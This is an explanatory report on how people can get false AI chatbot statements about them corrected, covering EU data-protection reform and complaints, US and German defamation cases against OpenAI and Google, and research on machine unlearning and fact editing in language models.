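The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the Council's position as a simplification. Helen McEntee, Ireland's foreign affairs and trade minister, said it would maintain "high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The governments rejected one of the Commission's larger changes and want to keep the present definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Their text would therefore leave the dispute over model weights unresolved.

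noyb calls the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. noyb's *AI* (2026), published two days after the agreement, argues that companies could use almost any personal data they can obtain, including old chats and data about people who have never been their customers. The Council's text refers to the right to object in Article 21 and to the general duties of controllers in Article 24, but noyb points out that both would apply anyway. If that is all the text contains, the Commission's unconditional right to object has gone. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, also concludes that the governments' position would weaken data protection.

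noyb reads the text as making such processing automatically lawful. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes it more cautiously, as allowing companies to rely on legitimate interest under Article 6(1)(f), which many already do although the legal position is disputed. The practical difference is whether a company would still have to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. Under the present Article 6(1)(f) it must, and it can lose.

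None of this is law yet. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the Council will then negotiate the text with the Commission's help, and any part of it could change.

As noyb and KIberblick describe it, Article 88bis concerns the legal basis for using personal data and doesn't remove the accuracy principle or the right to rectification. Quennerby could therefore still complain that the chatbot's answer about him is false. But he would find it harder to demand erasure by arguing that the developer had no right to train on text about him. Article 88bis would mainly weaken claims about memorised traits, because someone whose trait the model invented may not appear in the training text.

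## What complaints and lawsuits have achieved

noyb has twice asked European authorities to enforce the accuracy principle against OpenAI, and neither complaint seems to have led to a decision. In the United States, a radio host has lost a defamation suit against OpenAI, while two other people have persuaded judges to let their suits against Google continue. None of them has yet won damages or forced a company to correct a model.

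### A wrong date of birth

In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. noyb wanted OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI replied that it could not correct the data, only block it on certain prompts. noyb objected that blocking would leave the false date in the system, and that the GDPR covers data a company keeps to itself as well as data it shows to users.

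That objection holds if the model had learned a wrong date, but not if it was guessing, as DeepSeek-V3 did when asked for Kalai's birthday. Asking ChatGPT for the date 20 times in new conversations would have been an easy first check, because 20 different answers would have suggested that it was guessing.

TechCrunch reported in March 2025 that Austria's authority had passed the complaint to Ireland's Data Protection Commission in September 2024, and that the Irish authority was still handling it. The transfer follows from the GDPR's *one-stop-shop* rule, which gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority of the country where a company has its main or only European base. For OpenAI, that country has been Ireland since 15 February 2024.

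### Holmen's complaint

Holmen first complained to OpenAI himself and received a template reply. noyb then took his case to Datatilsynet, the authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it isn't an EU member. In noyb's *Complaint* (2025), dated 20 March, it asked Datatilsynet to:

- order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune its model (train it further) so that its answers about Holmen are accurate
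- restrict OpenAI's processing of his data during the investigation
- consider a fine

Holmen didn't ask for compensation, and he would receive none of the fine. If the model invented the murders, the request to fine-tune it is more useful, because engineers could train the model to answer that it has no information about him.

noyb wanted to keep the case out of Ireland. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin company was mainly a sales office, with 22 employees on LinkedIn, and that people in the United States made the important decisions about the model. If so, the one-stop-shop rule would not apply and Datatilsynet could act alone. No decision by Datatilsynet seems to be public, and it isn't clear whether Ireland has taken over the case.

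### The Italian fine and its annulment

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy on 30 March 2023, ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT. Twelve days later it agreed to suspend the ban if OpenAI met several conditions. One was that OpenAI provide a tool for people in Italy, including those who didn't use ChatGPT, to have inaccurate data about them corrected, or deleted if correction was technically impossible.

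OpenAI introduced a form for objections and deletion. It told the Garante that it was still researching how to make corrections and that people could send in requests in the meantime. Cross-Border Data Forum credits the ban with other quick changes, including a privacy notice and a way to opt out of training, but says there has since been a "near-total absence of formal enforcement" against such systems.

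On 2 November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign. The introduction to Chiara's *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (2025) lists accuracy among the breaches the Garante found, but this is a mistake. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the fine covered five other failures:

- OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the data leak.
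- It could not show that it had chosen a legal basis for training before it started.
- It did not properly inform people about its use of their data.
- It did not check users' ages.
- It did not run an earlier information campaign as ordered.

The Garante accused OpenAI of breaching the accuracy principle because ChatGPT produced inaccurate output. OpenAI replied that no language model can be 100% accurate and that it had always told users not to treat ChatGPT as an accurate source. The Garante considered the question far from settled. Chiara explains later in the same article that the Garante classified the alleged breach as still ongoing when Ireland took the lead in February 2024, and sent that part of the file to the Irish authority. So even if the fine had survived, it would have set no precedent on false statements about people.

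The Court of Rome annulled the Garante's decision against OpenAI on 18 March 2026. In Tribunale Ordinario di Roma's *Sentenza* (2026), the judge held that the Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but, having made no final decision, should have transferred all of it to Ireland a month later. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were complete before then, but the judge found no legal basis for that distinction. She did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR, and she left each side to pay its own costs. It is unclear whether the Garante has appealed.

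This ruling makes Holmen's position harder, but it doesn't bind Norway. The Garante had accepted that Ireland took the lead in February 2024, so the judge never had to consider noyb's argument that OpenAI's Irish company doesn't control the model. She also mentioned an exception that lets a national authority handle a complaint if the matter substantially affects people only in its own country. A false story about one Norwegian could fit this exception, though noyb did not rely on it.

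### What a defamation plaintiff has to prove

To win a defamation case in the United States, a plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact damaging to the plaintiff's reputation, was at fault, and caused harm. The details vary by state.

*Publication* means that the statement reached somebody other than the plaintiff. A chatbot's answer to a single employer could be enough. Holmen and Bernklau both found the false claims by entering their own names, so in an American court they would need evidence that the chatbot had also given the claims to someone else.

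The required level of *fault* depends on who the plaintiff is. Public figures have to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They have to prove it by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require. People who have joined a particular public debate count as public figures for statements connected with it.

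States can set a lower standard for private individuals as long as they require some fault, and they usually require *negligence*, a failure to take reasonable care. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that Torvald Quennerby went to prison for arson, and the employer rejects him. If Quennerby sued the chatbot's developer, he wouldn't have to prove that anyone there knew the claim was false, but he would have to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

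The origin of the false claim could matter a good deal here. If the chatbot always calls Quennerby an arsonist, the company might have found the problem by testing it with his name, and certainly could have after he complained. If the chatbot makes up a different story each time, the company can argue that it could not have foreseen this one.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia in June 2023. A journalist had asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT falsely answered that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. According to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters was not a party to the suit, and nobody had accused him of fraud or embezzlement.

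The court initially refused to dismiss the case, but ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence. It held that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. Quinn Emanuel lists four circumstances that the court emphasised: ChatGPT had warned the journalist that it couldn't access the document, OpenAI's terms stated that outputs could be inaccurate, he had his own copy of the real complaint, and he quickly recognised the answer as made up. He testified that he hadn't believed it at first and had confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.

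Walters also failed to prove fault. The court treated him as a public figure on gun rights and found no actual malice. He would probably have lost as a private individual too, because he presented no evidence of negligence. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that the court rejected one of his arguments because accepting it would have made OpenAI liable without fault. A private plaintiff therefore needs more specific evidence than proof that a model makes mistakes and that its developer knows this, such as testimony from an expert who can identify a precaution the developer should have taken.

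The part about the journalist is less likely to hurt other plaintiffs, because an employer who looks up an applicant usually has no document to check the answer against.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robert "Robby" Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over 22 statements that he says its AI products generated between 14 August and 17 October that year. They include false accusations of sexual assault, an invented criminal conviction, and a false story that he shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the AI made up the statements and sources for them. Google has not argued that any of the statements are true.

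On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. At this stage a Delaware judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether he could possibly win. Adams therefore did not decide whether Google's AI produced the statements or whether anyone besides the plaintiff read them. Google had also assumed, for this motion only, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so she didn't have to decide that either.

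Google first objected that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. He alleged that his children and colleagues had, that two strangers had approached him about such claims, and that Google's own AI had admitted giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Adams accepted these allegations for now because they were possible. The figure is very weak evidence, since the chatbot could have invented it, just as chatbots can invent criminal records, and nothing indicates that it could look up other people's conversations. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog, had already dismissed such admissions as "red herrings".

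On fault, both sides agreed for this motion that Starbuck is a public figure. He alleged that he had complained publicly to Google since December 2023 and that its legal department had received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements. Adams, who hadn't seen the letters, reasoned that they might have identified the same false claims and reached people who could have stopped them. Starbuck will eventually have to prove this, because actual malice depends on what the responsible people at Google knew, which a letter to the company doesn't prove by itself.

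Google also cited *Walters* and its own warnings that its AI can be wrong. Adams replied that the Georgia court had ruled after seeing evidence, while she had no evidence of what warnings users had seen. She added that Delaware law, unlike the test Google took from *Walters*, doesn't require the reader to have believed the statement. She also held that Starbuck's alleged emotional distress was enough harm to let the case continue.

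Google's AI allegedly stated four times in August 2025 that Starbuck had taken part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he had previously sued Meta because its chatbot falsely stated the same thing, and later dropped that suit. Two companies' chatbots are unlikely to have invented the same claim independently, so both may have drawn on similar text. Or the Meta suit itself may have spread the association, because news reports about it put his name next to the attack. *Negation Neglect* found that models can learn a claim from text that labels it false, and a search-based system could misread the same reports. If this happened, suing over a false claim risks spreading it, and that risk is greater for private people than for Starbuck, who already had a large public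 record.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's case is the clearest example of an apparent confusion between two people. In 1997, Keene pleaded guilty to a drug conspiracy and received a ten-year sentence. He then agreed, in exchange for a pardon, to gather evidence for the FBI against a fellow prisoner, a suspected serial killer. That prisoner was convicted, and Keene's conviction was expunged. Keene's memoir of these events became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

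He alleges that four of Google's AI Overviews made false claims about him between 24 May and 27 June 2025. The claims, as quoted in Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026), were that he:

1. was serving life without parole for multiple convictions
2. was serving life without parole for murdering three women
3. "was convicted of drug trafficking"
4. was serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina

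On 14 September 2026, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois allowed Keene to sue over all but the third. Like Adams, he assumed that the allegations were true and left the dispute over warnings for later. He also rejected Google's argument that users could have checked the linked Wikipedia page, reasoning that a citation makes a summary look verified, so many ordinary users would see no reason to click it. He distinguished *Walters* because someone who searches for "Jimmy Keene net worth" is looking for facts, whereas the journalist in Georgia had asked a chatbot to produce work for him and had seen many signs that the result was wrong.

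This reasoning is useful to private individuals because it concerns the reader rather than the plaintiff's fame. It applies less clearly to a chatbot without search, which cites no source.

The three surviving claims fit the other prisoner much better than they fit Keene. That prisoner was the suspected serial killer, and he is reportedly serving life without parole in Butner. In Magnussen and Böhme's terms, this is probably an error of role or identity, because a model that invented a crime would be unlikely to name the other man's prison.

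Misread search results are the more likely cause. If the Wikipedia page that all four Overviews allegedly cited discussed both men, the system could easily have attached one man's sentence to the other while summarising it. But the model could also have learned to associate the two names during training, since they must appear together in many reviews and articles about the series. It could have attached the sentence to Keene because of that association and then cited whatever page the search returned.

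Google could test both explanations. It could ask the same model about Keene with search turned off to see whether the life sentence still appeared. It could also replace Keene's name in the retrieved page with an invented one. If the model then gave the invented man a life sentence, it must have misread the page, because it could not have learned anything about him in training.

The error seems to have come back. In an amended complaint of 14 October 2026, described by Bot Mutiny, Keene alleges that an Overview repeated the claim about Butner on 15 June 2026, about a year after the first. He also alleges that other Overviews called him a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin" between July and September. He says that he complained to Google three times in 2025 and that it apologised each time. Proof of this would be strong evidence that Google knew about the problem, but as a limited public figure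 he must still prove actual malice. He asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and apparently for $250 million later in it. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny reported on the complaint.

### What each route can deliver

A case in Munich shows that an order to stop can come faster than damages, although it concerns two publishing companies and not a person. A Google AI Overview falsely linked the publishers to dubious business practices when users searched for their names with the word "scam". It had confused them with other companies, according to *Google Found Responsible for AI-Generated Search Results*. The court held Google directly responsible and ordered it to stop. The case number dates from 2026 and UTS (2026) reported the order on 3 July, so the publishers waited about six months at most. The order is temporary, and Security Management reports that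 Google planned to appeal.

| Route | What a claimant can get | Cost to the claimant | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to a data protection authority | An order to correct, delete or restrict data, but no compensation | Normally no fee | No known decision after more than two and a half years (date of birth) and 20 months (Holmen) |
| US defamation suit | Mainly damages | Lawyers' fees, usually even after a win | Walters lost after about two years; Starbuck and Keene passed the first stage after nine months and about a year |
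| Injunction in Germany | An order to stop repeating the claim | Court and lawyers' fees, which the loser normally pays | A temporary order for two companies within about six months |

A person in the EU who wants compensation for a GDPR breach has to seek it separately in court. American plaintiffs can win money without getting a correction. Keene's amended complaint asks for money but not for a correction, so even if he won, Google's AI could produce the same claim about him again. A large award would give Google a strong reason to prevent that, but the court wouldn't have specified how.

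German law may suit private people best, because a claimant doesn't have to prove fault to get an order against a false statement. It is still unclear how far such an order applies when a chatbot words the statement differently each time.

Most of these results concern people with a public profile. The complaint about a date of birth was for a public figure, and Walters, Starbuck and Keene all have to meet the actual malice standard or were held to it. Holmen is the only private individual. A private plaintiff in the United States would find fault easier to prove, especially if the model kept repeating the claim after the plaintiff sent the company the exact prompt and answer. Publication would probably be harder to prove, because it requires showing that someone else saw the claim. Keene can name friends and relatives who saw the Overviews, and strangers asked Starbuck in person about the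 accusations. But if an employer reads that Quennerby is an arsonist and hires somebody else, Quennerby may never find out that he has a case.

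## Removing an association from the weights

No complaint or lawsuit has yet forced a company to remove a false claim about a person from a model's weights. If removal worked, it would protect people better than any block on a chatbot's answers. A block works only inside the service that applies it, but developers such as Meta publish their models' weights, and anyone can run a copy without the developer's filters. A false link in the weights can also affect indirect tasks, such as scoring job applications. If the link were gone, it couldn't affect any of these uses. (Copies that people have already downloaded would stay as they are, unless their owners replaced them.)

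*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These data are the *forget set*, and the data whose effects should remain are the *retain set*.

### Retraining without the text

The most thorough method is to delete the forget set from the training text and retrain the model from scratch. Staufer calls this *exact unlearning*. It is expensive and requires the full training text, unless the developer split the text in advance and can retrain only the part of the system that used the affected portion. Most research is therefore on *approximate unlearning*, which adjusts the existing weights without proof that the result matches a retrained model.

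Even retraining can harm other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) trained models on text containing real email addresses, then repeated the training without some of the addresses. Removing some people's addresses could lead the model to memorise other people's. Adding new addresses also made the model reproduce up to about 7.5 times as many of the others. A developer that removes text about one person would therefore have to check what the new model reveals about everyone else.

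### Training against a forget set

Approximate methods usually continue training with both sets. Let $F$ be the forget set, $R$ the retain set, and $L(S)$ the average NLL per token of the answers in a set $S$. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the usual goal as

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{forget}}(F) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(R)$$

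The first term penalises the model for keeping the unwanted answers. The second penalises it for losing the others, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tested four versions:

| Method | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | $-L(F)$ |
| Gradient difference | $-L(F) + L(R)$ |
| KL minimisation | $-L(F) + D(R)$ |
| Refusal training | $L(F_{\text{idk}}) + L(R)$ |

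Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make the answers in the forget set less probable. $D(R)$ measures how far the model's next-token probabilities on the retain set have moved from those of the original model. $F_{\text{idk}}$ pairs the questions from the forget set with answers such as "I do not know the answer".

Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the negative log-likelihood of an answer can rise without limit. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes a model that answered a question about an invented author with "always always always". Its scores on the removed facts were all zero, as they would be after perfect forgetting, but it produced the same sort of repetition when asked about real authors and world facts.

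*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, slows down as it succeeds. Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as a variant of methods that train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. NPO needs only the worse answers, which are the forget set. Let $r$ be an answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises the average of

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)$$

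where $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. This changes the weights in the same direction as gradient ascent, but multiplies the size of each change by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the answer becomes less probable. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is about 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less probable than before.

*Direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, also needs better answers for the model to prefer. The model can generate these by making up false descriptions of the person, but that would be a terrible choice for someone like Holmen.

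### Editing one fact

An editing method changes a single fact and tries to leave everything else alone. The best-known one is ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues developed together with causal tracing. It treats a matrix $W$ in one of the MLPs as a lookup table. The numbers $k$ that represent a name go in, and the numbers $Wk$ that represent a fact about the person come out. To make the model produce a different fact, represented by $v^*$, ROME replaces $W$ with

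$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v^*$. The term $C$ summarises the inputs that $W$ usually receives and is meant to keep the change small for other names.

These edits remove little of what a model has learned about a famous person. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) tried ROME and two later editors, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, on a Llama 3.2 model. The model's score on facts about the people was 39.7 before the edits and between 37.2 and 38.7 after. Gradient ascent reduced the score to 1.6, but it also raised the model's *perplexity* from 13 to 976. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, so the model could hardly have been usable.

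This is a hard test for an editing method, because a model associates hundreds of facts with a famous person. But Hochman and colleagues found that a model can often recall the same fact through a second set of layers, which suggests that changing even one fact may take more than one edit.

### Invented authors and famous people

Maini and colleagues designed TOFU with a private individual in mind, someone mentioned in a single Wikipedia article. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. The researchers trained two small models, Llama 2 7B and Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs and then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors were invented, the researchers could also train a comparison model that had never seen the material to be forgotten.

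For each question, they compared the probability of wrong answers with that of a reworded right answer:

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/n}}{P(\text{right answer} \mid q)^{1/n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in the answer concerned. They then used a statistical test to check whether these ratios differed between the unlearned model and the comparison model. A p-value above 0.05 meant that the test couldn't tell the two apart.

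None of the four methods reached 0.05 when the model had to forget two authors, even after ten passes through the forget set. Some runs reached it with 10 or 20 authors, but only by making the model unusable. The damage was greatest for the other invented authors, smaller for real authors and smallest for general facts about the world. Later methods did better on small requests. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) found it fairly easy to make a model forget two authors, but gradient ascent and gradient difference still quickly degraded the model when it had to forget more authors.

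*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) tests removal on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, such as Stephen King. Researchers receive only the person's name and the model, as a company might after a real request, so Jin and colleagues had the model write its own forget set. They then tested the model with 13,131 questions about the people and 11,379 about related subjects. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 8B over 100 people, removed one at a time. A score is roughly the percentage of the right answer that appears in the model's answer.

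| Method | The person | Related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 79.6 | 90.7 | 53.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 41.9 | 79.0 | 52.5 |
| DPO with made-up descriptions | 41.9 | 55.2 | 25.8 |
| NPO | 26.2 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| Refusal training | 33.1 | 67.4 | 59.3 |

NPO removed the most, but the model still reproduced about a quarter of the right answers. DPO halved the trivia score, probably because it had rewarded the model for making things up.

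### Removing one person in 2026

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, developed a more systematic way to build a forget set from a name. Their method, MAGE, asks the model about the person ten times and, for real people, keeps whatever comes up in at least two answers. It then asks further questions about those items and turns the results into training examples. It also builds a set of questions about related people, whom the model should remember. The researchers tested MAGE on Llama 2 7B with eight of the famous people from RWKU:

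| Method | The person | Related subjects | General trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.678 | 0.690 | 0.406 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.537 | 0.638 | 0.296 |
| Gradient difference | 0.486 | 0.584 | 0.247 |
| NPO | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.166 |

The strongest method cut the score for the person by half, but it also cut the score for related subjects by 41% and the trivia score by 59%. This result isn't clearly better than the 2024 results, although the models and the selection of people differ.

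The results for TOFU's invented authors were more encouraging. With a forget set from MAGE, gradient ascent made a model forget two authors well enough to reach a p-value of 0.054, but the model's overall usefulness score fell from 0.63 to 0.52. A private person who appears in a single article may therefore be easier to remove than a celebrity, as Maini and colleagues had hoped. Still, a p-value just above the threshold shows only that the test didn't detect a difference.

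### Forgotten facts that come back

People who run a model on their own computers often compress it first, by rounding its weights to a few possible values. This *quantisation* can undo unlearning. If $w_{\max}$ is the largest weight in a group and $N$ the number of bits per weight, the rounding works like this:

$$Q(w) = \Delta \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{\Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{w_{\max}}{2^{N-1}}$$

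Suppose $w_{\max}$ is 0.8 and unlearning changes a weight from 0.531 to 0.522. With four bits, $\Delta$ is 0.1, and both numbers round to 0.5, so the change disappears. With eight bits, $\Delta$ is 0.00625, and the two numbers round to different values.

To protect the rest of the model, unlearning usually changes the weights very little, so compressing the model can undo much of the change. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before four-bit compression and 83% after it. They tested unlearning on news articles and the Harry Potter novels, but compression would work the same way on facts about a person. This is a serious problem for the main argument for deletion, because other people are likely to compress the copies outside the developer's control.

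Newer unlearning methods withstand compression better. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery of removed knowledge after compression to eight or four bits. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) found that removed knowledge partly returned for news, where its score rose by 9.4 points to 28.8, but not for books. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) made unlearning considerably more robust by perturbing only about 0.1% of the weights.

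Further training can also bring back removed information, as several studies cited by Staufer show. Borkar and colleagues found that information can even return by accident during ordinary training. Some email addresses that a model had stopped producing reappeared after it trained on text that shared parts of them. Another 177 addresses became recoverable only some time after the model had seen them. When the researchers repeated the training without passages that contained similar names, only ten of these became recoverable. Companies update their models regularly, so they would have to check again for a removed association after every update.

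The wording of a question also matters. After gradient ascent, the Llama 3 model in Jin and colleagues' test scored 31.6 on direct questions about the person but 46.7 on altered ones, some of which were in French, German or Spanish. The researchers didn't report the languages separately. Someone who checks only whether "Who is Torvald Quennerby?" gives a harmless answer could easily miss an association that an altered question would still bring out.

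A company would receive more than one request. For comparison, Staufer cites an average of 47,000 requests a month to remove links from Google's search results. When Jin and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove several people at once, the model began to collapse at 30 people. DPO and NPO couldn't remove groups of people while preserving the rest of the model, but refusal training remained fairly stable. The experiment didn't test requests that arrive one after another, as real ones would.

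### A false trait may have no forget set

All the experiments so far removed things that a model had learned from known text. With a false trait, the contents of the forget set depend on how the trait arose:

- If a web page falsely calls Quennerby an arsonist, the forget set is that page and its copies.
- If the model confuses a court reporter with the defendants she wrote about, the source is her own accurate articles. Removing them would also remove evidence that she is a reporter.
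- If the model confuses Quennerby with a namesake who did commit arson, the source is accurate text about somebody else.
- If the model fabricated the arson, there is no source, so the forget set is empty.

In the last case, exact unlearning has no text to remove, so the developer would retrain on the same data and the new model would be as likely to invent a crime as the old one. Magnussen and Böhme also expect errors of role, relation and identity to be harder to fix than a simple wrong fact.

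Engineers could put the false answer in the forget set, since gradient ascent works on any sentence, even one absent from the training text. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a forget set doesn't match what the model has learned. The researchers chose 20 of TOFU's invented authors and divided 15 facts about each into three groups of five. The model learned two of the groups. They then applied unlearning to one of these, either alone or together with the third group, which the model had never learned. The table gives the average probability of the right answers before unlearning and after 60 steps of gradient ascent.

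| Forget set | Learned facts in the forget set | Learned facts left out of it | Facts about other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.995 |
| Learned facts only | 0.312 | 0.624 | 0.658 |
| Learned and never-learned facts | 0.292 | 0.382 | 0.412 |

The model retained facts that the request left out about as well as facts about other authors, so removing part of what a model has learned about someone doesn't remove the rest. Adding the facts it had never learned hardly improved the forgetting but did a lot of extra damage to its knowledge of the other authors.

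The researchers explain this with *gradients*, the directions in which the weights would have to change to raise the NLL of some text. If $g_F$ is the gradient for the forget set and $g_D$ the gradient for other data $D$, one step of size $\eta$ changes the average NLL of $D$ by about

$$\Delta L(D) \approx \eta\, \langle g_F, g_D \rangle$$

The overlap between two gradients is large when they point the same way. The gradient for a fact the model had learned mostly concerned the author it described. When the model had never learned the fact, there was no memory of it to remove, so the gradient overlapped with the gradients for everyone else.

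The model didn't memorize a fabricated arson either, so trying to unlearn it would probably disturb general patterns, such as how the model writes about trials. The cases differ in that the model does produce the arson, while it had little reason to produce the never-learned answers. If it produces the arson consistently, as GPT-3 produced villains for " petertodd", there may be something specific to the name that unlearning can target.

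Kim and colleagues accept such cases. They question the model about a person and keep every claim that it repeats consistently, even a false one, because users would still see it. They discard claims that later answers contradict, so they would probably have discarded the changing stories about Holmen's brother. MAGE can similarly miss claims that rarely come up. If a chatbot calls Quennerby an arsonist in one answer out of 100, the chance that the claim appears in at least two of ten answers is about 0.4%.

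Automatic questioning also picks up a lot of material that the model never learned. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, never-learned items made up 91% of the forget set (the items to be removed) produced by simple free recall, and 54% of the set produced by their own method. Staufer proposes WikiMem for finding what to remove, but it can find a false trait only if somebody supplies the false value.

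Gradient ascent may not require a developer to know which claims about a person are true, but it seems to weaken everything the model associates with that person. Li and colleagues varied the share of correct statements in MAGE's forget sets from 0% to 100%, and gradient ascent worked about equally well throughout. MAGE's questions have the person's name as the answer, as in "Which artist released Blank Space in 2014?", so training on them makes the name less probable whether the statement is true or not. The model would therefore lose Quennerby's true profession along with the arson.

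### Less truth, more room for invention

Removing true facts could even make a false accusation more likely. Suppose that the training text contains several newsletters about Quennerby's work for his sailing club and some race results with his name. None of it mentions arson, but the chatbot occasionally invents a crime for him. Let $a$ be the probability that it answers a question about him instead of declining, $m$ the probability that an answer relies on true facts it has memorised, and $c$ the share of invented answers that include a crime. Then

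$$P(\text{false crime}) = a\,(1-m)\,c$$

With made-up numbers and $c = 0.2$ throughout, different remedies would have these effects:

| State of the model | $a$ | $m$ | False crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.2% |
| True facts removed, name still familiar | 0.50 | 0.10 | 9.0% |
| Everything removed, name unfamiliar | 0.05 | 0 | 1.0% |
| A true fact strengthened | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.5% |

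In the second row, the developer has removed the newsletters' facts, but the model still recognises the name from the race results. If a familiar name switches off the model's default of declining, as the research on known-name features suggests, it will still answer about half the time, but with almost no true facts to draw on. The risk rises from 1.2% to 9%. Deletion helps only if it reduces $a(1-m)$, so the model has to decline more often as it loses facts.

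No published experiment seems to have removed true facts about a private person from a model and counted the crimes it then invents. In related work, Jin and colleagues examined examples in which models tended to give wrong answers after gradient ascent, DPO or NPO, and usually declined to answer only after refusal training. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026), which uses unlearning to stop models from inventing software packages, cites Tan and colleagues, who say that aggressive unlearning damages the model, while cautious unlearning leaves it to fill the gap with new fabrications. Their solution was to train the model to respond with something like "I'm not sure" as part of unlearning.

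The usual scores can count a false claim about a person as successful forgetting. RWKU measures how much of the right answer a model still gives, so "He is a convicted arsonist" scores the same as "I don't know". On TOFU, a model gets a higher truth ratio when it assigns more probability to wrong answers, and the only limit on this is the comparison with a model that was never trained on the fictional author in question.

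TOFU's fictitious writers would be well suited to testing whether deletion increases false accusations. Researchers could remove the facts about one writer from a model, ask it hundreds of open questions about that writer, and count the false accusations. They could then put the same questions to the original model and to one never trained on that writer. If the unlearned model made the most false accusations, deletion would be the wrong remedy for people in Quennerby's position.

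### Putting a true fact in

Adding a true fact may work better than deleting a false one. If "arsonist" becomes less probable, other words become more probable, and "fraudster" may be among them. Making "optician" much more probable reduces the probability left for all the false alternatives at once. Engineers also don't have to find the source of the false claim. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) presents a method for removing unsupported claims but acknowledges that a gap in a model's knowledge may call for correction instead. Magnussen and Böhme likewise object that unlearning only deletes or suppresses personal data and doesn't supply the correct information.

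The *Negation Neglect* experiments lend this some support, since models treated false claims as true much less often when the training documents also gave the true version of events. But those claims were about celebrities and well-known events, and the experiments used further training rather than a single edit.

A single edit may also be too narrow. If Quennerby's new entry covers only his job as an optician, it can correct the model's answer to "What does he do?" but not to "Has he ever been in trouble with the police?", because being an optician doesn't rule out having committed arson. The developer would therefore have to audit the model again after the edit.

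In return, Quennerby would have to prove who he is and provide at least one fact that distinguishes him, which the model could then repeat to anyone who types his name. He might choose something harmless, such as his sailing club, but he would have to report changes and repeat the request for every company and probably every new model. If another Torvald Quennerby drives a bus in Minnesota, the edit could make the model call him an optician too.

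Someone who wants a model to say nothing about them could ask the developer to train it to decline questions about them. In Jin and colleagues' experiment, refusal training reduced the score on direct questions about the person from 76.4 to 13.4. But the score on fill-in-the-blank sentences fell only from 85.9 to 72.7, so the model still had most of the facts. It also began refusing direct questions about related subjects, and its score on those dropped from 85.3 to 45.6.

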